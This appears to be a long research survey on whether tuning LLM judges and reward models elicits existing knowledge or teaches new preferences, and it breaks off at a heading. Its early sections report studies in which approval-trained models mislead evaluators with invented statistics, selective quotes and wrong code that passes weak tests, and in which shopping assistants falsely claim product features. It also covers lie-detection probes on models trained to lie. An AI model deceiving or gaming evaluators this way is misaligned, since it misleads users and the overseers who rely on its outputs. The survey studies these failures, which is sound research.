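|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after training, but barely more of the outputs were correct. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or quoting selectively. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on each task as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

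For comparison, the researchers rewarded models for correct outputs instead. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. The training method was the same, so the difference came from what the reward measured.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues don't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. A probe that had detected deliberately planted bad code in another model did little better than guessing on these models' answers. The models may have had no better judgement to use, in which case the training taught them to be persuasive but didn't override anything they knew.

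Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found better evidence in *Machine Bullshit* that a model can keep its knowledge but stop using it. They studied shopping assistants trained with human feedback to satisfy customers straight away. A customer asked for a product with a particular feature, and the assistant had private information about the cheapest option. When the information didn't mention the feature, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed the feature was missing or unsuitable, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

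Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. The relevant facts were in the prompt, so this is weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining. But it shows that training for approval can lead a model to ignore information it still has.

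### Principles and reliable labels

Someone who thinks tuning only elicits what a model already knows can accept all this and reply that the problem is easy to fix. If ratings lead the model to use the wrong judgement, developers can write down the right one or collect a few labels from people who know the subject.

Some training already uses written principles to tell a model which of its judgements to use. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* explains that in Constitutional AI, a model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers and to generate preference data. One of these principles is about whether an answer is truthful. A model applying it to the rice question would favour B, provided it connected the principle with what it knows about the toxin. The assistants that Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained without human labels are also evidence for this reply, since their only guidance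 was to be helpful, harmless and honest.

The LIAR test is evidence that telling a model which judgement to use doesn't always work. The prompt asked plainly about factual accuracy, but most methods' answers still tracked politics. The test used a small base model that couldn't reason before answering, though. A capable chat model would probably follow the same instruction much better, partly because post-training has already taught it to follow instructions. Some of the information needed to choose the right judgement would therefore have come from earlier tuning.

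Reliable labels can also settle which judgement a model should use, if they include cases where the competing judgements differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much this matters with a simple game. A model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true number but lie about it to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either one.

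Jayabahu trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally conversations to find the true number had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked almost every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the game is unusually easy because the prompt states the number. Still, the true number could be read from the model, and training on labels from ally conversations alone had produced a probe that detected something else.

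Checking a probe on more labels of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. In another of Jayabahu's tests, on a Llama model, two probes were 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same conversations with the rival, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) treats its comparison of eight published probes as mainly a comparison of their training data, because the data affect how well a probe separates the intended concept from others that occur with it.

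A few reliable labels may therefore be enough, but only if people choose the right pairs. If informed and uninformed raters would differ on 2% of pairs, expert labels on 500 random pairs would include only about ten that help. An expert who already suspected that friendly answers were winning comparisons about food safety could write ten such pairs in an afternoon. Even well-chosen labels don't always work. In GENIES, a handful of labels largely corrected one unwanted behaviour, but many more failed to correct another.

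Developers can also change what raters know before they choose. In *RLHS* (2025), people or models give feedback after seeing a simulated outcome of following the advice. Training on this feedback instead of immediate feedback produced advice that served users significantly better and kept their satisfaction high. For the rice question, raters would read a simulated account of the next day before choosing an answer.

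In the hardest cases, even experts can't supply the labels, and people have to hope that labels on easier cases will carry over. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give the most encouraging evidence for this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on the easiest questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with Bob in the prompt. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

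Two label-free methods recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on everyone's questions, but both recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions alone. Choosing trustworthy examples therefore helped even though the methods used no labels except the one bit that sets a probe's direction.

Mallen and colleagues used easy and hard questions from the same task, such as adding small numbers and adding large ones. Canavan and colleagues took their easy labels from a different task than the one they tested, and those labels didn't reliably keep probes from following the professor or the party. Similarly, easy labels about food may help a judge with harder questions about food but do little to show it when people wrongly approve of legal or financial advice.

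## Preferences a model cannot know until it is told

Wen and colleagues designed one preference test so that ICM, their method for training without human labels, would fail it. They imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept the pairs in which only one poem used the word "sun", and counted that poem as the preferred one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was asked only which poem in each pair was better. After training with ICM, it did no better than random guessing.

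The model could surely tell whether a poem contained the word "sun", but neither it nor a far more capable model could have known that this reader cared about the word without being told.

The unlabelled poems contained a clue, because "sun" appeared in exactly one poem of every pair and few other words would. Suppose the first pair has 160 other words that appear in only one of its two poems, and each has a 20% chance of appearing in only one poem of any other pair. After five pairs, about 160 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.26 wrong words would remain on average. A program that searched for such words could therefore find "sun" without any labels. The search wouldn't reveal whether the reader loved or hated the sun, which takes one more bit of information. And nobody would run it without already suspecting that the reader's taste depended on a single word.

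### Coin flips, rules and tastes

How much labels can teach a judge depends on how much pattern there is in the preferences.

Suppose someone decides between each pair of poems by tossing a coin, and sticks to the result for ever. A large enough model could memorise 1,000 of these preferences, but it would still score 50% on new pairs, however it was tuned.

The sun rule is just as arbitrary, but it is short and uses a concept the model already has. A few well-chosen labels can convey it, as with the 1,024 rules for comparing answers, and it then applies to every new pair.

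A real community's choices depend partly on what almost everyone likes, partly on its own habits, and partly on chance. Suppose that general taste determines 40% of its comparisons, its own habits determine 30%, and chance determines the other 30%. A judge that knows only general taste gets the first 40% right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. A judge that also knows the community's habits scores 40 + 30 + 15 = 85%, the highest accuracy possible.

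In this example, a judge can do fairly well without knowing anything specific to the community. Learning the community's habits also raises the judge's accuracy by only half the share of comparisons those habits decide, because it was already guessing half of those correctly.

### The votes of a writing forum

Fein and colleagues took their story comparisons from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers. Upvotes there depend on more than taste, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Every story needed at least 10 upvotes, and they dropped pairs whose totals were within 25% of each other. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed more pairs until length gave no advantage.

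This filtering mattered more than the number of labels. A one-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on 395,000 pairs selected without accounting for posting times levelled off at about 65% accuracy. When it was tuned on about a million pairs selected to account for posting times but not length, it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. The extra labels mostly taught it things about Reddit that have little to do with fiction.

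The small models tuned on the 43,827 filtered pairs beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without tuning, by 78% to 73%. If everything else were equal, those five points would mean that habits unknown to Claude determine about one comparison in ten. But Fein and colleagues didn't tune Claude on the same pairs, and doing so might have raised its score by more or less than five points.

The prompted judges may also have had help identifying whose preferences to apply, because three of the six candidate prompts asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. Naming the site is a simple way to elicit whatever a model already knows about what Reddit users like.

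When Fein and colleagues tuned judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. They suggest that written reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. The judges may also have learned to reason according to GPT-4.1's taste instead of the forum's, because they were trained on explanations by GPT-4.1, which itself scored only 70% on the test.

Some of the forum's taste carries over to other readers. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 of the prompts, then used their tuned Llama judge to pick the best and worst for each. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The tuned judge's lead was much smaller than on the forum's own stories, either because the crowd workers had different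 tastes or because the AI-written stories were harder to tell apart.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares capable models with tuned versions of themselves, a comparison LitBench lacks. Li, Wang and colleagues trained judges on 60,000 preference pairs covering chat, code, mathematics, safety and writing, including some LitBench training pairs. Gemma 3 12B scored 67.0% on LitBench before tuning and 69.6% after tuning with their best method. Qwen3-4B rose from 62.8% to 65.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pairs left Gemma at 66.7%, slightly below its untuned score.

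These gains are far smaller than the 20-point gap between Fein and colleagues' tuned and untuned Llama judges. This may be partly because the forum's votes were only one of several sources in the mixture, so the models had less chance to learn how its users vote. The Llama judge also scored 58% before tuning, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to compare stories at all, which Gemma could already do fairly well.

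### Writing that trained raters prefer

*Beyond Correctness* introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark that uses trained raters instead of Reddit voters. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, from poems to product manuals. The researchers first removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors. Raters then scored the rest for creative quality, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better.

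The reward models averaged 58.2% and the prompted models 53.9%, but nearly all of that lead comes from one of the seven reward models, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other six averaged about 54.5%.

The four reward models that output only a score averaged 52.7%, while the three that write out their reasoning first averaged about 64.6%. The paper's abstract reports 81.8% for reasoning reward models in general, but that is the score of one model, and the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English. The results may also contain a copying error, because two of the score-only models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, even though one model is almost four times the size of the other.

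The researchers tested existing reward models and trained none of them on these raters' choices. The benchmark therefore compares models tuned on other people's preferences with models that were only prompted to judge. It can't show how much a model would improve if it were trained on these raters' preferences.

The prompted models also lacked information that the raters had. Raters received eight hours of training and detailed guidelines for each genre, while the models' prompt mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested whether written criteria would help newer models on a sample of the same benchmark. They showed the models each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

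| Judge | Accuracy when asked | Accuracy with criteria | Pairs where order changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% |

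Criteria helped only GPT-5.2. The newer and larger models agreed with these raters no more than Qwen3-32B did, so general ability did not predict agreement well.

The last column shows that some of the low scores have little to do with taste. A judge that picks the same position in both orders gets half marks on that pair, however well it can judge writing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 62% of pairs. Its overall accuracy of 58.4% therefore implies an accuracy of about (58.4 − 31) / 38 ≈ 72% on the pairs where order made no difference. Those pairs were probably easier, but the overall score evidently understates how well the model can predict the raters' choices. The same calculation gives only 57% for Kimi-K2.6, so its low score does seem to reflect disagreement with the raters.

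Post-training may make such failures more common. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions as judges of stories. Every post-trained judge failed a basic competence check that both base models passed when asked which story was more creative. Some of the post-trained judges defaulted to one answer position when given scrambled text. A model can therefore score poorly zero-shot on creative writing because post-training damaged a judgement that the base model could make.

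### What academic journals publish

Few communities record their taste as thoroughly as academic journals do. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) collected articles published after June 2025 in eight fields. They reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, then asked models which of four journal tiers had published it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

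Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3% accuracy and GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9%. Gong and colleagues then tuned three smaller models on about 2,100 to 5,600 labelled ideas per field, which raised their accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points. In management, the best tuned model reached 59.2%. Journal editors and editorial board members in that field averaged 36.2% individually, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time.

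Much of the gap came from models not knowing where the tiers begin and end. A quarter of the management ideas belonged in the bottom tier, but six of eleven leading models never put any there. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in a single tier. To do well, a model has to know which ideas the field prefers and how strictly the field judges them.

Comparing two ideas removes that problem, because the judge only has to pick the one from the higher tier. Tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on the four tiers in management from roughly chance to 55.0%. On pairs, it scored 76.0% before tuning and 84.3% afterwards, although it had never trained on pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% on pairs without tuning.

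The rise from 76.0% to 84.3% is better evidence for tuning than the five points on LitBench, because it compares one capable model before and after tuning. But it doesn't show what the model learned from the labels. Each label belongs to a journal, and journals favour certain topics, so the model may have learned which topics go with which tier. Gong and colleagues reply that untuned models would do better than chance if surface cues were enough. But a model can use a cue such as topic only if it knows which topics go with which tier, and the labels provide that information.

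*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses a different record of what researchers value. It pairs articles from the same field and year and labels the one with significantly more citations as better. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to build up and depend on authors' networks and the journal's prestige. A model could understand the ideas in both articles perfectly and still need to be told which record of researchers' taste to predict.

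A community's taste can also change. Gong and colleagues tuned one copy of a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and another on more recent ones. On articles from after June 2025, the first copy scored 46.7% and the second 58.3%. The first put about 50% too many ideas in the top tier, which they attribute to rising standards. The first copy also had fewer training examples (3,368 compared with 4,479), which could explain some of the gap. If standards did rise, a model whose pretraining ended before the change would have the same problem, and more reasoning about old articles wouldn't solve it.

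### One person's taste

A judge that predicts a community's overall preferences well may still predict its individual members' preferences badly. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, and compared each user's ranking with everyone's combined ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings. The two methods may differ so much because one person's votes are too few for a reliable ranking. Users also ask about different topics, so two people with the same taste could prefer different chatbots. The low correlations therefore probably exaggerate how much tastes differ.

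Existing judges are only moderately good at predicting what an individual wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs an answer that follows a particular user's criteria with one that violates them, and the best reward model chose correctly 75.9% of the time. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), small reward models tuned on human ratings of personalised answers correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well without that tuning. The human raters themselves agreed only moderately, and an outsider's rating may not match what the user would say.

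Wang and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison between prompting and tuning a model for individual users. They gave judge models a user's past choices either as preference pairs in the prompt or through small changes to the model's weights. The table shows accuracy on new choices for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The first results column is for a judge trained on everyone's choices with no information about who made them.

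| Dataset | Same judge for everyone | User's choices in the prompt | User's choices in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 51.1% | 61.3% |

Two of the three shared judges did no better than chance, because the simulated users want different things and the judges couldn't tell them apart. On UF-P-2, a user's past choices contained enough information to do much better, but adding them to the judge's prompt hardly helped. Another method that adjusts weights for each user reached 69.6% on that dataset, so the advantage of adjusting weights doesn't depend on one update rule.

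The models in this experiment had at most about a billion parameters. Larger models usually learn better from examples in a prompt, so the gap might shrink or disappear with a leading model. The experiment also used simulated users. In two of the datasets, their preferences came from different measures of answer quality, and in the third, from combinations of existing reward models.

*PRISM-X* (2026) did test real people, though it asked models to write answers rather than judge them. Participants saw four models' answers to the same prompt and picked their favourite. They chose the model fine-tuned for them personally 31.8% of the time, a fine-tuned model without personalisation 28.5%, the base model 22.0%, and a model with information about the user in its prompt 17.7%. Telling the model about the user had made its answers less popular. Most of the personalised model's lead over the base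 model was present without personalisation, so that part reflects tastes that participants shared.

Real individuals are hard to study because each can label only so many pairs. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) uses comparisons of research proposals from seven researchers, with 15 from each for the judge to learn from and another 10 for testing. With 70 test pairs in all, a judge's measured accuracy could easily be ten points too high or too low by chance. Fifteen labels could identify a simple rule, but a judge would have to base most of its verdicts on what scientists generally value.

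### A taste newer than the training data

Asking a strong model is not always enough. The example of the sun-loving reader shows this in principle, and GPT-4.1's improvement on pairs of research ideas shows it for a real community. Naming the target or listing criteria in the prompt can help, but on creative writing even good models given criteria often did little better than chance.

The results from LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench don't show that tuning taught a model anything it didn't already know. Both compare different models, and neither includes a long list of labelled pairs in a judge's prompt. LitBench's votes also reflect one forum's habits, which a model could have learned from years of posts during pretraining.

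Testing on new stories doesn't rule out that the model already knew the preferences it was tuned on. All of LitBench's test stories date from 2023 or later, and all of its training stories are older, so a tuned judge couldn't have memorised the answers. But readers can like a new story because of old tastes, which the model could have learned about in pretraining. A test can separate new information from elicited knowledge only if the tastes are newer than the model's pretraining data.

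Suppose a magazine appoints a fiction editor whose tastes have never been public, a few months after a model's pretraining data end. The editor chooses between 1,000 pairs of newly submitted stories. Researchers set aside 400 pairs for testing and use the other 600 as labels. They then try the same model in four ways:

- with a request to pick the better story;
- with the editor's own description of what makes a good story;
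- with all 600 labelled pairs in the prompt;
- after tuning on the same 600 pairs.

The comparison is fair only if there are few enough labels to fit in a prompt. LitBench's stories average 550 words, so one pair is about 1,500 tokens. A million-token prompt would hold fewer than 700 pairs, but Fein and colleagues tuned their judges on 43,827. Measuring any advantage that tuning gains from tens of thousands of labels would therefore require a different test.

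If the labels helped as much in the prompt as they did in tuning, the model would have needed the information but not the tuning. If tuning on the same labels helped more, it would have either used them better or improved how the model compares stories. If neither helped, the editor's taste might be ordinary, or 600 pairs might be too few to reveal it.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with the previous editor, whose choices the magazine had published for years before the model's pretraining ended. Both editors would judge the same stories, and every prompt would name the editor. Suppose 600 labels raised accuracy by twelve points for the new editor and by four for the previous one. If the two editors were equally consistent and their tastes equally unusual, the eight-point difference would roughly measure what the model had learned about the previous editor in pretraining.

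## Whether training can improve the judgement itself

Tuning may also improve how a judge works out which answer is better. Suppose a user asks how much €2,000 will grow to in five years at 3% interest, compounded yearly. One answer says €2,318.55 and the other €2,300. A capable model has already learned that people prefer the correct answer, but it has to do the calculation to find out which one is correct. If it picks an answer without calculating, it may choose the one with friendlier wording. Training it to calculate first would make it a better judge.

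### Rewarding the right verdict

Developers train judges to reason before choosing with much the same reinforcement learning that they use for mathematics. For each preference pair, the judge writes several evaluations, each ending in a verdict. A program gives an evaluation a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the evaluations with one another:

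advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of eight evaluations reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right evaluation then has an advantage of about 1.29, and each wrong one about −0.77. Training makes the words in the right evaluations more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero, so the pair provides no training signal.

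Training the judge doesn't require anyone to label its reasoning. If the judge reaches the right verdict more often when it redoes a sum, training makes it redo sums more often.

### Three reasoning judges

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the AI company DeepSeek trained a judge that writes its own principles for each request, uses them to criticise the answers and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

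The researchers had first tried using principles without this training. On a set of hard chat comparisons, Gemma 2 27B was right 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. The researchers also had GPT-4o write principles and kept only those that led it to correct verdicts. With these, Gemma reached 68.0%. Gemma could evidently apply better principles than it wrote itself, but finding them required another model and correct labels.

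Reinforcement learning raised the average accuracy of a Gemma model, previously tuned only on general instructions, from 66.1% to 68.7% on four sets of comparisons. Accuracy was 69.9% with the full recipe, which first fine-tunes the judge on sampled critiques that reached the right verdict.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) have their judge classify each request as reasoning or ordinary chat. For reasoning requests, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the answers, while for chat it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies it. They fine-tuned Qwen models on about 8,700 evaluations by stronger models, then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

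On RewardBench, Qwen2.5 32B averaged 85.8% when prompted and 91.4% after training. It improved from 86.3% to 95.2% on reasoning and from 74.3% to 83.1% on hard chat, but fell from 95.8% to 95.3% on easy chat. Most of the average gain didn't depend on written reasoning, since the same model tuned on the same data to give only a verdict scored 90.9%. Written reasoning made a bigger difference on another benchmark, RMB, where the reasoning judge scored 73.0% and the verdict-only judge 65.9%.

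The stronger models' evaluations may also have taught the judge something new. In one example, a judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose a tidy list of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge also trained on the stronger models' evaluations gave accuracy the most weight, identified some of the listed symptoms as atypical, and chose the other answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the second judge's better criteria to knowledge it gained from those evaluations.

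Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, provide a cleaner test because they used neither human preference labels nor evaluations by a stronger model. They built 22,000 pairs of answers automatically. For 17,000 chat requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, producing a plausible answer to the wrong question. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B before and after reinforcement learning on these pairs.

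| Benchmark | What the judge has to pick | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | The correct answer | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| JudgeBench | The correct answer to a hard question | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| RM-Bench | The better answer, despite differences in style | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| FollowBenchEval | The answer that obeys every instruction | 52.2% | 69.3% |
| PPE Preference | The answer a person voted for | 65.9% | 66.3% |

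JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing at random would score 25%.

The training made Llama much better at picking the correct answer but hardly changed how well it predicted people's votes. The gain on PPE Preference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance with about 10,200 pairs. A smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, got better at predicting the votes, going from 56.4% to 60.3%, but still did worse than the larger model without tuning.

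Liu and colleagues got a similar result on the same benchmark of votes. Their reasoning judge scored 64.7%, while a reward model they tuned from the same Gemma model to output only a score reached 68.3%. Written reasoning also lowered accuracy on LitBench's stories. However, reasoning does not always make judgements of taste worse, since the smallest RM-R1 judge did far better than any other reward model on WritingPreferenceBench.

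These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly improves checking. They don't rule out that reasoning could help with taste, because J1's training pairs contained no human votes.

### Steadier verdicts

J1 improved partly because the order of the answers influenced it less. On PPE Correctness, the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs when the researchers swapped the answers. They then trained a version that earned a reward only if it was right in both orders, and the figure fell to 28.7%.

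When each pair of answers was shown in only one order, this version was only about four points more accurate than the untuned model. But the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 30.2% to 43.9%. The share on which it chose the same answer in both orders rose from 55.9% to 71.3%, and accuracy on those pairs rose from about 54% (30.2 / 55.9) to 62% (43.9 / 71.3). The training therefore made the judge more consistent and somewhat better at picking the better answer.

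### Judges trained since then

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a judge that writes out its verdicts had reached 88.3% on JudgeBench by October 2026. When the developers limited each evaluation to 4,096 tokens, the score fell to 83.7% because some evaluations ran out of room before reaching a verdict. A low score can therefore reflect unfinished reasoning rather than poor judgement. The developers built the judge for a model that specialises in Indian languages, but have not checked it against the preferences of people who speak them.

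JudgeBench measures correctness, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of taste. RewardBench is also becoming less informative because, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes, reward models are already close to its maximum score.

Reasoning judges also hold up better, though not perfectly, when developers train other models to score well with them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with small judges and checked the results with a much larger one. The models eventually got very high scores from the small judge that trained them. By the larger judge's scores, those trained by non-reasoning judges became very bad, while those trained by reasoning judges peaked higher and then declined less.

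### Many attempts at the same problem

A model that checks answers better after training may have already been able to check them but rarely did so, in which case training only elicited the ability. Researchers have debated the same question about mathematics and code, where reinforcement learning clearly makes models more accurate.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem before and after training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

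pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 64, this is about 96%, so a problem that the model solves only one time in 20 nearly always counts as one it can solve.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

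An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model use its existing reasoning more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, they found that training a weaker model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what it could solve. In line with their first finding, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

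### Solutions the base model never found

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning.

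A better reply is to train a model whose pretraining data researchers know completely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did this with an artificial language of letters. Its rules allow certain strings to be replaced with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The researchers pretrained a transformer on chains of these replacements. They then trained it with reinforcement learning to reduce a long string to one target letter, rewarding only correctly formatted attempts that ended in the right letter.

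The model had only 256 tokens per attempt, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. During training, it began to combine rules, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a", which takes two steps under the original rules. After about 12,500 training iterations, these shortcuts had become more common than single steps.

On the two hardest sets of problems, the pretrained model found no solutions in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on its own successful attempts helped early on, then levelled off, partly because the model also copied invalid shortcuts that happened to end in the right letter. The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

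This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that pretraining did not supply ready-made. It is weaker evidence about what the pretrained model could do under better conditions, because each set of problems had only 16 items and the token limit made the shortcuts necessary. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems by the slow method.

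Whether reinforcement learning builds such combinations seems to depend on what the model has already learned. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to apply separate functions to strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, and this skill carried over to longer chains. Ordinary next-word training on the same data did not have this effect. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k result holds only on tasks where the base model already does well.

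*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning creates new combinations only when a model has the component skills. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), the component skills alone weren't enough. Reinforcement learning extended short chains to longer ones when the model had seen some short chains in fine-tuning, but otherwise brought no improvement.

More detailed rewards can help too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model had about a 0.5% chance of producing a particular solution. Rewarding only complete success failed to teach the model that solution, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@256 and accuracy on one attempt by adding a teacher's guidance on problems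 near or beyond the model's limit, which gave the model information as well as practice.

### When every step is familiar

The dispute depends partly on what counts as already having an ability. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models that act over many turns, for example by writing code, getting the test results and trying again. The trained models continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

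Yet the trained models did not usually choose better individual actions. When the base and trained models faced the same situation in a coding task, the trained model's next action was better only 46.8% of the time, though this rose to 67.3% right after a mistake. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to each of the trained model's actions, even though it was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence.

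Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model has a 60% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the solution about once in 27,000 attempts. Someone who thinks tuning only elicits what a model already knows could say the model already had every step, while someone who disagrees could say it didn't have the solution in any useful sense. Checking a long proof or comparing two programs also takes many steps, so training could improve a judge considerably even if each step was already familiar.

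### Why every judge passes pass@k

However this dispute ends, pass@k can't show whether a judge has latent knowledge of preferences. There are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guesses at random has a 1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97% chance of picking the preferred answer at least once in five tries.

Even a judge that picks the preferred answer only 10% of the time has a pass@64 of 99.9%. Yue and colleagues recognise that guessing is a problem in mathematics, and they regard code as a more reliable test because a guess will almost never pass every unit test. Guessing is a bigger problem when the choice is between A and B, since a random guess is right half the time.

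Guessing also makes it harder to train a judge's reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO favours sound reasoning even when it rewards only right answers. In their analysis, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned attempt is

(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

Here c is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α is the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β is the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. β may be close to zero in a hard mathematics problem, but in a choice between two answers it is 0.5 when the reasoning has nothing to do with either. If α is 0.9, α − β is then only 0.4, so the training signal is weaker, and half of the evaluations with irrelevant reasoning are rewarded.

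One remedy is to reward judges for matching human reasoning as well as for reaching the right verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this produced gains of more than 7% on JudgeBench compared with rewarding the verdict alone. When training did not reward the verdict, judges began giving verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. Human reasons also contain more information than a one-bit label, so a judge trained this way may learn more about what people value as well as get better at checking.

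### Counting votes instead

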